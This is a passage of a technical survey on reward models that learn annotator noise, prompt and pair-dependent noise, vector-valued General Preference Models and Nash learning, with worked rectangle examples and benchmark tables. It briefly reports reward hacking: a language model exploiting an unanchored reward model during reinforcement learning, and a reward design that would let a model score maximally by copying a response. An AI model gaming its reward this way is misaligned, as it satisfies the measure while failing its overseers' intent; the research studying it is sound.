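Suppose the thresholds are −1 and 1. One response exceeds the lower threshold 84% of the time and the upper one 50%, so z_1 = 1, z_2 = 0, s = 2 and r = 1. Another exceeds the lower threshold 98% of the time and the upper one 50%, so s = 1 and r = 1. The two have the same mean, but the second has half the noise. The upper threshold alone is not enough to detect this difference, because both responses exceed it equally often.

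The method recovered both the means and the standard deviations in a simulation where the anchor labels came from the same noisy values as the preferences. Real preference datasets rarely include anchor labels, so Fang and colleagues scored every response with a Skywork reward model or a DeepSeek-V4 judge and generated the labels from those scores, using the 25th and 75th percentiles as thresholds.

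This weakens the link to the theorem, which assumes that anchors and human choices share the same noise. A reward model gives a text the same score every time, so its labels don't reflect inconsistency in people's judgments. The learned standard deviation may partly measure how hard it is for the network to predict the other model's score.

### Accuracy with and without anchors

Fang and colleagues trained on the share of annotators who preferred each response, after dropping pairs on which annotators were evenly split. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for several sizes of Llama model.

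| Model size and training data | Bradley–Terry | Learned noise, no anchors | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1B, MultiPref | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| 3B, MultiPref | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 80.4% |
| 8B, MultiPref | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 83.1% |
| 3B, HelpSteer3 | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 83.8% |
| 8B, HelpSteer2 | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 87.6% |

Learning the noise level without anchors usually made little difference. Anchors helped a lot on MultiPref but hardly at all for the 8B model on HelpSteer2. On PPE-Preference, a benchmark of human preferences, the 3B model trained on MultiPref scored lower with Skywork anchors (56.3%) than with ordinary Bradley–Terry training (59.3%).

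The anchors may have helped simply by adding information from a stronger model. The Skywork model alone scores 93.1% on RewardBench, more than any model in the table, and none of the competing methods received the anchor labels. But copying cannot explain the whole gain, because the DeepSeek-V4-Flash judge scored 81.7%, and two of the models above that beat Bradley–Terry by several points using its anchors scored higher than the judge.

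None of these benchmarks tests whether the model correctly estimates how much disagreement comes from small reward gaps and how much from high noise. Accuracy depends only on which response has the higher mean reward. Fang and colleagues also measured how well the predicted probabilities matched the labels, but those probabilities depend only on the ratio of the gap to the noise.

The learned noise was useful for choosing responses. Fang and colleagues scored each response by r + Φ⁻¹(q)·s, where a low q penalises noise. With q = 0.1, a response with r = 2 and s = 2 scores −0.56, while one with r = 1.5 and s = 0.5 scores 0.86. In best-of-N sampling, lower values of q selected responses that a larger reward model scored higher. The anchored models also kept working throughout reinforcement learning, whereas the language model soon learned to exploit the version without anchors. Penalising noise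 could help in this way even if s measures the reward model's own unreliability and depends little on the annotators.

### Noise that depends on the prompt

A vague question can make all of its answers hard to rank. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, therefore give each prompt its own noise scale q:

P(1 over 2) = σ((r_1 − r_2) / q(prompt)).

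They train a language model with DPO, using its implicit rewards and margin labels. In their main version, a label whose grade corresponds to a margin m has the loss

−ln σ((r_w − r_l − m) / q).

We can determine q from the margins because their sizes are known in advance. Suppose annotators prefer i to j, j to k and i to k, all with a margin of 1, and we know the value inside σ for each pair. Adding the first two values and subtracting the third cancels the rewards and leaves (−1 − 1 + 1)/q = −1/q, which determines q. If the margin for i and k were 2, the result would be 0 for every q. Khorasani and colleagues prove that, in general, q is identifiable unless we can assign one number to each response so that every margin equals the difference between the numbers of the two responses being compared.

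Real labels do not include the values inside σ, and most prompts in the training data have only one pair of responses. Khorasani and colleagues therefore fit a single network that predicts q from features of the prompt. They first train five auxiliary language models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and use each one to estimate reward gaps on the remaining fifth. The fit tends to lower q where the estimated gap is larger than the margin and raise it where the gap is smaller.

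The best version also divides each implicit reward by the length of the response. With Llama 3.1 8B and HelpSteer3, it had a 65.3% win rate against ordinary DPO on 800 prompts, judged by a Skywork reward model and counting ties as half a win. With q fixed at 1, the same method had a 56.6% win rate against DPO. The version with a learned q had a 57.7% win rate against the version with a fixed q. These results come from one random seed.

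The gain need not come from measuring noise correctly, because dividing by q also changes how much each pair affects training. If two pairs have the same value inside σ, the one with q = 2 affects training half as much as the one with q = 1. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (Kruzhilov, 2026) describes the same double role for DPO's coefficient β. β equals the weight of the penalty for moving away from the starting model divided by the scale of the annotators' noise, and it also multiplies the gradient. In the paper's experiments, the initial gradient was proportional to β, to within about 2%, over a twentyfold range.

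### Noise that depends on the annotator

Some people judge more carefully than others. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, model this with

P(1 over 2) = σ(κ(x) · (r_1 − r_2)),

where x is the annotator's profile and κ is what they call rationality. A high κ means little noise, and a negative κ means that the annotator tends to pick the worse response. Doubling κ and halving all the rewards would leave the probabilities unchanged, so Liu and colleagues fix the weight of one profile feature at 1. This sets the scale by convention.

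The extra data are annotators' characteristics, such as age, education and familiarity with language models. Liu and colleagues fitted the model to 42,306 comparisons from PRISM. Compared with the baseline group for each characteristic, κ was 0.28 higher for people aged 55 to 64, 0.20 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models, and 0.08 lower for people unsure whether they had used such a model directly.

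These differences in κ may not reflect care or expertise. The model has one reward function for everybody, so people with consistent but unusual tastes would also seem to have a low κ.

Liu and colleagues also calculated confidence intervals for the rewards and chose among N responses using the lower limit instead of the estimate. The responses chosen this way scored higher on a separate reward model in 17 of 20 comparisons. Both methods used the same estimated rewards, so these comparisons don't test whether modelling annotators helps.

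### A distribution over scores

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences*, do not assume that the noise is normal. Their model gives each response a probability for every score from 1 to 9, taken from the probabilities that a language model assigns to the nine digits. If p_1(a) is the probability that response 1 scores a, then

P(1 over 2) = Σ_a p_1(a) · Σ_{b<a} p_2(b).

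The distribution can have two peaks, for instance when half the annotators love a response and half dislike it. The method works with ordinary preference labels and can also use labels of "good", "normal" and "bad", which steer the scores towards 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. Like anchors, these labels tie the scores to an absolute scale.

A 32-billion-parameter model trained this way averaged 74.2% on four benchmarks. Training the same base model with the Bradley–Terry loss gave results 1.1 to 2.1 percentage points lower. The quality labels improved accuracy for all four model sizes on a benchmark of answers whose correctness can be verified, but the 32-billion-parameter model's average over the four benchmarks fell to 73.9%.

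The formula counts a tie as a win for neither response, which affects near-copies. If two responses are both certain to score 5, each has zero probability of winning. An annotator forced to choose still names a winner, so training pushes the model to widen their score distributions or move them apart.

### Four rectangles

A model that gives each response its own noise level can fit the percentages for Tversky and Russo's three rectangles. If A is larger than both B and C by 1, standard deviations of 0.68 for A and B and 2.17 for C reproduce all three percentages. In this model, C is hard to judge in every comparison.

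This no longer works when there is a large and a small rectangle in each of two shapes: L1 and S1 in the first, L2 and S2 in the second. Suppose people pick the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the shapes match and 67% of the time when they differ, and split evenly between rectangles of equal size. The even splits imply equal means, so each large rectangle exceeds each small one by the same gap δ. Since Φ(1.036) = 0.85 and Φ(0.440) = 0.67, the variances must satisfy

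- Same shape: s_L1² + s_S1² = (δ/1.036)² and s_L2² + s_S2² = (δ/1.036)²
- Different shapes: s_L1² + s_S2² = (δ/0.440)² and s_L2² + s_S1² = (δ/0.440)²

Adding the two equations in the first line gives the sum of all four variances as 2(δ/1.036)², or 1.86δ². Adding the two in the second line gives the same sum as 2(δ/0.440)², or 10.33δ². The two results are equal only if δ is zero, which would make every comparison an even split.

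Letting the means vary does not help, because the two same-shape gaps always have the same total as the two different-shape gaps. Each same-shape gap is 1.036 times the standard deviation of its difference, and each different-shape gap is 0.440 times. The different-shape standard deviations would therefore have to add up to 1.036/0.440 = 2.36 times the sum of the same-shape ones. But both pairs of variances have the same sum, T. Two standard deviations whose variances sum to T add up to at least √T and at most √(2T), so the ratio is at most √2, or about 1.41.

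A noise scale for each prompt fails too. All four rectangles belong to one question, so δ/q is the same in every comparison of a large rectangle with a small one, and the model predicts the same accuracy for all of them. A noise scale for each annotator fails for the same reason if the same people judge all the pairs.

Distributions over scores can partly escape, because the proof for single responses assumes normal noise. Suppose each rectangle has two equally likely scores.

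| Rectangle | Possible scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | 2 or 8 | 5 |
| S1 | 1 or 7 | 4 |
| L2 | 4 or 6 | 5 |
| S2 | 3 or 5 | 4 |

The larger rectangle wins 75% of the time when both rectangles have the same shape and 50% of the time when their shapes differ, and rectangles of equal size tie. The positions of the distributions' peaks encode the shape. The solution is contrived, and two shapes already use eight of the nine scores.

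Even with a learned noise level, a reward model with independent scores cannot reproduce some patterns of choice. Suppose the shop in Savage's story sells two bicycles and two ponies, and one of each kind has a small extra that makes it better. The child always picks the better bicycle over the plain one, and likewise for the ponies, but wavers between any bicycle and any pony. If the scores are independent, every score of the better bicycle must exceed every score of the plain one, and the same holds for the ponies. If the plain bicycle sometimes beats the better pony, at least one of its scores must exceed one of the better pony's, and therefore every score of the plain pony. The better bicycle would then always beat the plain pony, so the child could not waver between them.

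### Noise that depends on the pair

Correlated errors remove the contradiction. If c is the covariance between the errors on two responses, the normal model becomes

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(s_1² + s_2² − 2c)).

The correlation of 0.82 that explains the three original rectangles also fits all four, if it applies within each shape and the errors are independent across shapes.

The covariances are difficult to learn. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, prove that with three or more items, infinitely many combinations of means and covariances produce the same pairwise choice probabilities. In the simplest case, all the responses are equally good, and each response in a pair is chosen half the time whatever the correlations.

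They also prove that asking people to pick the best of three responses provides the missing information. For example, suppose two responses are near-copies and the third is different, but all three are equally good and equally noisy. People choose the third response a third of the time if the errors are independent, 43% of the time if the errors on the near-copies have a correlation of 0.82, and half the time if those errors are perfectly correlated. Rankings like those OpenAI collected for its early RLHF models contain this kind of information, but a loss that treats each pair separately doesn't use it.

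Cherapanamjeri and colleagues interpret the correlations mainly as patterns in taste, where someone who likes one item will probably like another. They report better personalisation on several real datasets. Pooled choices would not separate these tastes from each person's own errors. Chawla and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they could not tell correlated noise from a mixture of rankings without modelling the covariance explicitly.

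A simpler option is to calculate the noise from the distance D between the two responses' embeddings:

P(1 over 2) = Φ((r_1 − r_2) / √(a + b·D²)).

This adds only two unknowns, a and b, for the whole dataset, while a full covariance model needs a value for every pair. If δ = 1 and D is 0 for rectangles of the same shape, the percentages fit a = 0.93 and, across shapes, b·D² = 4.24. The constant a keeps the denominator above zero. Without it, a tiny error in the reward gap between near-copies would become a near-certain preference. If similarity mainly makes differences harder to notice, b could be negative, as long as a is large enough to keep the total positive.

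We can estimate a and b from pairwise labels, up to a common scale, only if the same responses, or responses with related features, appear in both similar and dissimilar pairs.

Robotics has a model with a similarity term in its denominator, but it solves a different problem. Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, wanted to predict which path a person would choose when many of the options are nearly identical. They make the probability of choosing path i proportional to

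e^(r_i) / Σ_j S(i, j),

where S(i, j) is the similarity of paths i and j and the sum runs over all the options, including i itself. Near-copies therefore share probability instead of each adding to the total.

In one experiment, a group chose between a left and a right path of equal length and took the left one 47.5% of the time. A second group was also offered two more paths close to the right one. The standard model predicted that the left path's share would fall to 23%, and the LESS model that it would stay at 47.5%. The observed share was 41%. With 37 people in the second group, this differs significantly from 23% but not from 47.5%.

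With only two paths, the similarity terms in LESS cancel, leaving the Bradley–Terry model. The denominators are S(1, 1) + S(1, 2) and S(2, 2) + S(2, 1), which are equal because similarity is symmetric and every path is equally similar to itself. LESS can therefore correct for the number of near-copies in a larger set, but it predicts no effect of similarity on a pairwise label.

There appears to be no published reward model that sets its noise level by how similar two responses are and has been tested on human preferences between chatbot answers. Similarity is not an input to Ada-Pref's scaling factors. Bakshi and colleagues estimated the relationship such a model would need but did not train a reward model with it.

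### Explaining away real quality gaps

A learned denominator can shrink a reward gap that should be large. Suppose two accounts of the Moon landing differ only in a misspelt name, and another two differ only in the date. Both pairs have the same cosine similarity, and in both, 95% of annotators choose the correct version. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model would fit a reward gap of 2.94 to each pair. A model that has learned to divide the gaps between near-copies by 0.2 would fit a gap of only 0.59 to each. That may be right for the misspelling, but it makes a serious factual error look minor.

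Comparisons with other responses could correct this. If annotators compare all four accounts with the story of the astronauts' day, the wrong date should reduce its account's votes much more than the typo does. Without such comparisons, the two pairs have identical labels and cosines, so the model has no basis for treating them differently.

A high noise level is just as ambiguous. If annotators often miss the wrong date and only 55% choose the correct version, the fitted gap is 0.2 when the denominator is 1 and 2 when it is 10. The gap of 2 is closer to the truth here, but the same 55% could come from two paraphrases that differ slightly in style, for which 0.2 would be closer.

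The fitted noise can also reflect factors unrelated to annotators. Khorasani and colleagues warn that their prompt scale may depend on unclear tasks or errors by the auxiliary models. They prove that without length normalisation, a prompt whose responses vary more in length can get a larger scale even when the margins and the rewards per token are the same. They keep q between 0.5 and 2, so it can change the ratio of two gaps by at most a factor of four. A similar limit on pair-dependent noise would still allow the factor of 2.36 needed for the rectangles.

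Testing a model on held-out preference labels cannot show whether it has mistakenly attributed a real difference in quality to noise. A better test would be to plant errors of known severity in both pairs of near-copies and pairs of very different responses, then check whether equally severe errors lower the reward by the same amount.

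## The General Preference Model

A heteroscedastic model still gives each response a single average reward. *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces that reward with a vector (a list of numbers) and calculates the log-odds of a preference from the two responses' vectors. Its General Preference Model (GPM) can therefore fit the rectangle percentages, as well as cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

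### Scoring a pair of vectors

For vectors of two numbers, a = (a_1, a_2) and b = (b_1, b_2), the preference score is

s(a, b) = a_1b_2 − a_2b_1,

and the probability that people prefer the first response is σ(s). Zhang and colleagues write the score as (Ra) · b, where R is the matrix with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0). R turns a by 90 degrees into (−a_2, a_1), and the dot product with b gives the formula. R is skew-symmetric, meaning that flipping it across its diagonal reverses the sign of every entry.

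Swapping the responses flips the sign of the score, because b_1a_2 − b_2a_1 = −(a_1b_2 − a_2b_1). If the model gives one response a 70% probability of being preferred, it gives the other 30%, whichever comes first. Two responses with identical vectors score a_1a_2 − a_2a_1 = 0, so the model gives each 50%.

The score also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from a to b. Three responses whose vectors have length 1 and are spaced 120 degrees apart form a cycle in which each beats the next 70% of the time. If the second number is 1 for every response, so that each vector is (r, 1), the score is r_i − r_j and the model reduces to Bradley–Terry.

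For longer vectors, the model splits the numbers into pairs, applies the same formula to each pair and adds the results, using weights that the network calculates from the prompt. Zhang and colleagues call these vectors preference embeddings. Unlike the embeddings used to measure similarity, they come from training on preference labels.

### The three rectangles in two dimensions

The following vectors reproduce all three of Tversky and Russo's percentages, which no scalar reward can do:

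A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.735), C = (0, 0.708).

| Comparison | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 × 1.735 − 0 × 0 = 1.735 | 85% |
| A over C | 1 × 0.708 − 0 × 0 = 0.708 | 67% |
| B over C | 0 × 0.708 − 1.735 × 0 = 0 | 50% |

B and C tie because their vectors point in the same direction. C's vector is shorter, so its comparison with A is closer to an even split. This fit resembles the one that gave C its own, higher noise level.

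The published model could not use these vectors, because Zhang and colleagues scale every vector to length 1 to keep training stable. In two dimensions, B and C could then tie only if they were identical or pointed in opposite directions, so A's scores against them would be equal or differ only in sign. With two more dimensions, the vectors A = (1, 0, 0, 0), B = (0, 0.87, 0.50, 0) and C = (0, 0.35, 0.94, 0) all have length 1 and fit the data if the model multiplies every score by 2.

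### Why four rectangles need four dimensions

Suppose there are two shapes of rectangle, each in a large and a small size, with L1 and S1 in the first shape and L2 and S2 in the second. People pick the larger rectangle 85% of the time when the shapes match and 67% of the time when they differ. Rectangles of equal size tie, so in two dimensions the vector for L2 must be a multiple m of the vector for L1, and the vector for S2 a multiple n of the vector for S1.

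- Within shapes, L1 scores 1.735 against S1. L2 scores mn × 1.735 against S2, which must also be 1.735, so mn = 1.
- Across shapes, L1 scores n × 1.735 against S2 and L2 scores m × 1.735 against S1. Both must be 0.708, and multiplying them gives mn × 1.735² = 0.708².

Together these require 1.735² − 0.708² to be zero, but it is 2.51. Since the numbers come in pairs, the next size up is four dimensions, which is enough:

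L1 = (1, 0, 0, 0), L2 = (0, 0, 1, 0), S1 = (0, 1.735, 0, 0.708), S2 = (0, 0.708, 0, 1.735).

Unit-length vectors work here too, because S1 and S2 have the same length and a common scale can make up for shortening them.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the model can reproduce any set of pairwise log-odds among n responses if it represents each response as a vector of 2n numbers. A developer therefore doesn't need to choose a distance formula in advance, which a moderate utility model requires.

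### One set of vectors, several explanations

Because the model is this flexible, its vectors don't show why a probability is unusual. In the Moon example of differing tastes, the first timeline beat the second 73% of the time and the story 55% of the time, and the second timeline would tie with the story. The vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0.20) fit these results. They have the same layout as in the rectangle example, although the results there came from comparison difficulty rather than taste.

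A real but unnoticed quality gap between B and C would also leave the percentages, and therefore the vectors, unchanged.

A vector's coordinates have no fixed meaning either. Without the unit-length rule, you can double every first coordinate and halve every second one without changing any scores. Separating quality, difficulty and taste still requires other evidence, such as measured areas or repeated labels from the same people.

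### Near-copies with one serious flaw

Because a response scores zero against itself, s(a, b) equals s(a, b − a). For vectors of length 1, the score therefore cannot exceed the largest prompt weight times the distance between the vectors. If a network gives similar texts similar vectors, it will predict that each is preferred about half the time.

This suits two paraphrases that nobody can tell apart, but not two accounts of the Moon landing when one has the wrong date and 98% of annotators catch it. The log-odds for 98% are 3.89. Zhang and colleagues divide scores by 0.1 during training, so with prompt weights of 1, the two accounts' vectors must be at least 0.39 apart, out of a maximum of 2. The network can learn this, but only if changing one date moves the vector a long way.

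A scalar reward network has the same difficulty with near-copies. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) describes the extreme case, where every response has the same embedding, so the model predicts 50% for every pair and hides all cycles. If the features don't encode the date, replacing the scalar with a vector won't help.

The 50% prediction for identical responses can also cause problems when searching for pairs worth labelling. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, trained a language model to write responses that expose errors in preference models. They point out that rewarding the language model for predictions close to 50% would let it get the maximum reward by copying the other response. They instead rewarded disagreement among several preference models, which is zero for an exact copy.

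### Results on cyclic data

Zhang and colleagues built four cyclic datasets from UltraFeedback, which rates responses on instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. They chose sets of responses in which, for example, A was more honest than B, B was more helpful than C, and C beat A on another rating. Each dataset had between 216 and 363 examples. GPM predicted 100% of the preferences in all four, while Bradley–Terry predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9%.

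Zhang and colleagues compare the Bradley–Terry model's results to random guessing, but a scalar model can score at most 66.7% on three-way cycles, because any ranking of three responses must contradict at least one of the three preferences. Three of the Bradley–Terry model's four results are close to that limit. The test pairs were different from the training pairs but came from the same dataset.

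The experiment confirms that GPM can learn cyclic preferences, but it provides little evidence about how often people have them, because the researchers created the cycles by changing the criterion from one comparison to the next.

### Reward benchmarks and a replication

GPM also scored higher than Bradley–Terry on RewardBench. In *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) retrained both models on the Skywork data and tested them on RewardBench and the harder RewardBench 2. The table gives the best GPM result among the vector sizes each team tried.

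| Base model | Benchmark | Who trained the models | Bradley–Terry | GPM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | 74.85% | 82.29% |
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | 79.76% | 80.99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | Zhang and colleagues | 90.56% | 91.90% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench | Huang and colleagues | 90.46% | 91.14% |
| Gemma 2B | RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | 55.93% | 56.40% |
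| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | Huang and colleagues | 70.10% | 70.08% |

The largest gain, 7.4 percentage points, shrank to 1.2 in the replication, mostly because the retrained Bradley–Terry model was much better. On RewardBench 2 the two methods were nearly equal.

Even the original gain may have little to do with cycles or similarity. A scalar reward could in principle rank every pair in RewardBench correctly, because the benchmark compares only one pair of responses per prompt, so GPM's advantage must come from how the network learns.

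### Adding a scalar back

Huang and colleagues also criticise the model's geometry. In two dimensions, a response beats only those whose vectors lie within the half-circle ahead of it. The members of a cycle are spread around the whole circle, so no response can beat all of them. In four dimensions, a response can beat them all, because one pair of numbers can represent the cycle and the other pair can represent the overall winner's lead. Huang and colleagues argue that for any fixed number of dimensions, there are still some cycles for which no response can beat every member.

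Their hybrid model adds an ordinary reward gap to the vector score:

s(i, j) = (r_i − r_j) + (vector score of i and j).

It scored 57.63% on RewardBench 2 with Gemma 2B and 70.95% with Llama 3.1 8B, slightly above both other methods. The gains are hard to distinguish from noise. With larger vectors, removing a component from the Llama version raised its score by as much as 0.58 points.

Splitting preferences into a scalar part and a vector part doesn't necessarily isolate quality in the scalar part, because the scalars can still depend on how hard the responses are to compare. In the decomposition that Huang and colleagues use, a response's scalar is its average score against all the responses, including itself. For the rectangles, these averages are 0.81 for A, −0.24 for C and −0.58 for B, so C still leads B by 0.34 although their areas are equal. The vector part contains a loop of 0.34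 from A to B to C and back to A, even though the choices contain no cycle.

### Choosing responses without a scalar reward

A scalar reward ranks every response on one scale, which best-of-N sampling and standard reinforcement learning both require. Under GPM, how good a response looks depends on which response it is compared with, as with rectangles B and C.

Nash learning deals with this by treating training as a game. Two language models answer the same prompt, and each tries to write the answer that people would prefer. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, at which neither could do better by changing its strategy alone. If P(π over π′) is the chance that people prefer an answer from π to one from π′, training looks for

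max over π of min over π′ of P(π over π′).

Since both players have the same options, a model at the equilibrium wins at least half the time against any opponent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) introduced this approach for language models. The preferences can come from any model that predicts pairwise choices, including GPM.

When one response beats every other, the equilibrium always chooses it, but when the preferences form a cycle, it mixes responses. In the snack experiment, preferences among M&M's, Fruit Snacks and Reese's formed a cycle with equal winning margins, so the equilibrium offers each snack a third of the time. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that supporters of Nash learning see this greater diversity as an advantage.

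### Comparison difficulty in the Nash game

Nash learning can correct one of the errors that comparison difficulty causes in a scalar fit. In Xing's example, A beats B 60% of the time, A beats C 60% of the time, and B beats C 88% of the time. The Bradley–Terry fit wrongly ranks B first, while Nash learning chooses A because A beats both of the others more than half the time.

In practice, training keeps the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model. If τ is its weight, the equilibrium probability of each response is proportional to

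(its starting probability) × e^(w/τ),

where w is its win rate against the trained model's own answers. Let c be the share of those answers that are C. A's win rate minus B's is then 0.1 − 0.38c, so B has the advantage only while C makes up more than 26% of the answers. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* used τ = 0.008 in its main experiments. With so small a penalty C almost disappears, and if the three responses start with equal probabilities, A becomes over 200,000 times as likely as B.

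This works only if most people choose correctly in each comparison. If annotators overlook the wrong date, the two accounts tie and the game gives the accurate one no advantage. The game also doesn't account for how strongly people prefer a response, so one that 51% slightly prefer beats one that the other 49% strongly prefer.

### Training language models on pairwise preferences

Practical algorithms approach the equilibrium in steps. Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPPO) samples several answers to each prompt and estimates how often each would beat the others. It then raises the probability of answers with high win rates and repeats the process with the updated model. Zhang and colleagues' version, General Preference Optimization (GPO), replaces the win rate with the average score, which is a log-odds.

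They tested both algorithms on AlpacaEval 2.0, where GPT-4-turbo compares a model's answers with its own. After three rounds, training with GPM gave a higher win rate than training with a Bradley–Terry reward in all four comparisons, by 0.7 to 4.1 percentage points. But GPM also led to longer answers, averaging 3,249 tokens instead of 1,969 in one case. After correction for length, GPM's win rate was lower in all four comparisons, by 1.4 to 4.5 points. In Huang and colleagues' replication with SPPO and a different judge, GPM's length-corrected results were better by less than a point.

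In *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage. During training, they kept the score from each pair of dimensions separate and put all the scores on the same scale, so that no single feature, such as length, could dominate. Their model had a length-corrected win rate of 56.5%, compared with 41.9% for reinforcement learning on a scalar reward, and its answers were shorter.

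Much of this gain depended on the new training method. With a single pair of dimensions, the win rate was 44.2%. Scaling all the dimensions together lowered the win rate by about 4 points, and turning off a controller that detects over-reliance on one dimension lowered it by 3.7. Umer and colleagues tested one base language model and one source of preference data. They also warn that their method can amplify biases already in the GPM.

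The choice of game may also matter. Formenti and colleagues compared Nash learning with a method in which the second player sees the first player's answer before responding. That method's first player beat the Nash-trained model in 54.9% of an AI judge's verdicts on 500 prompts. However, Formenti and colleagues' own first player, which they had trained only to avoid disagreement among preference models, also beat the Nash-trained model.

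### Labels and computing cost

A scalar reward model can predict comparisons it was not trained on by adding reward gaps. Accordingly, Pukdee and colleagues find that the amount of data it needs depends on how well the comparisons connect the responses and on the size of the preferences. In a general preference model with unrestricted vectors, the scores for A against B and B against C barely constrain the score for A against C.

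The number of free quantities gives a rough idea of the difference. For 100 responses to one prompt, a scalar model has 99 free quantities, because only differences between rewards matter. Unrestricted vectors have 197 in two dimensions and 390 in four, after subtracting changes that leave every score the same. Learning each pair separately would require estimating 4,950 probabilities.

Formenti and colleagues calculate the cost of that last option when a scalar reward is in fact correct. They assume that people choose i over j with probability ½ + r_i − r_j and that each of the M pairs of K responses has n labels. With probability at least 1 − δ, the largest error in any choice probability is at most

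- √(ln(2M/δ) / 2n) when learning each pair separately
- √(2(K − 1) ln(2K/δ) / nK²) when learning one reward per response.

For the same guarantee at δ = 0.05, learning pairs separately requires about 3.5 times as many labels with 10 responses and 37 times as many with 100. These guarantees are upper limits on the error, and GPM should need fewer labels than a method that learns every pair separately. But if the scalar model is wrong, as it is for the rectangles, more labels won't remove its error.

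GPM's extra flexibility is hard to use with typical datasets because they have only two responses per prompt. Observing a preference loop requires at least three responses to the same prompt, each compared with the others.

GPM scores take little more computation than scalar rewards. To compare 500 responses, either model processes each response once, and GPM then combines the vectors with simple arithmetic. A model that reads both responses together has to process 124,750 pairs, and its output can change with the order of the two responses. But such a model can compare the two texts word by word, which might help it detect that they differ only in a date, whereas GPM has to encode each response separately.
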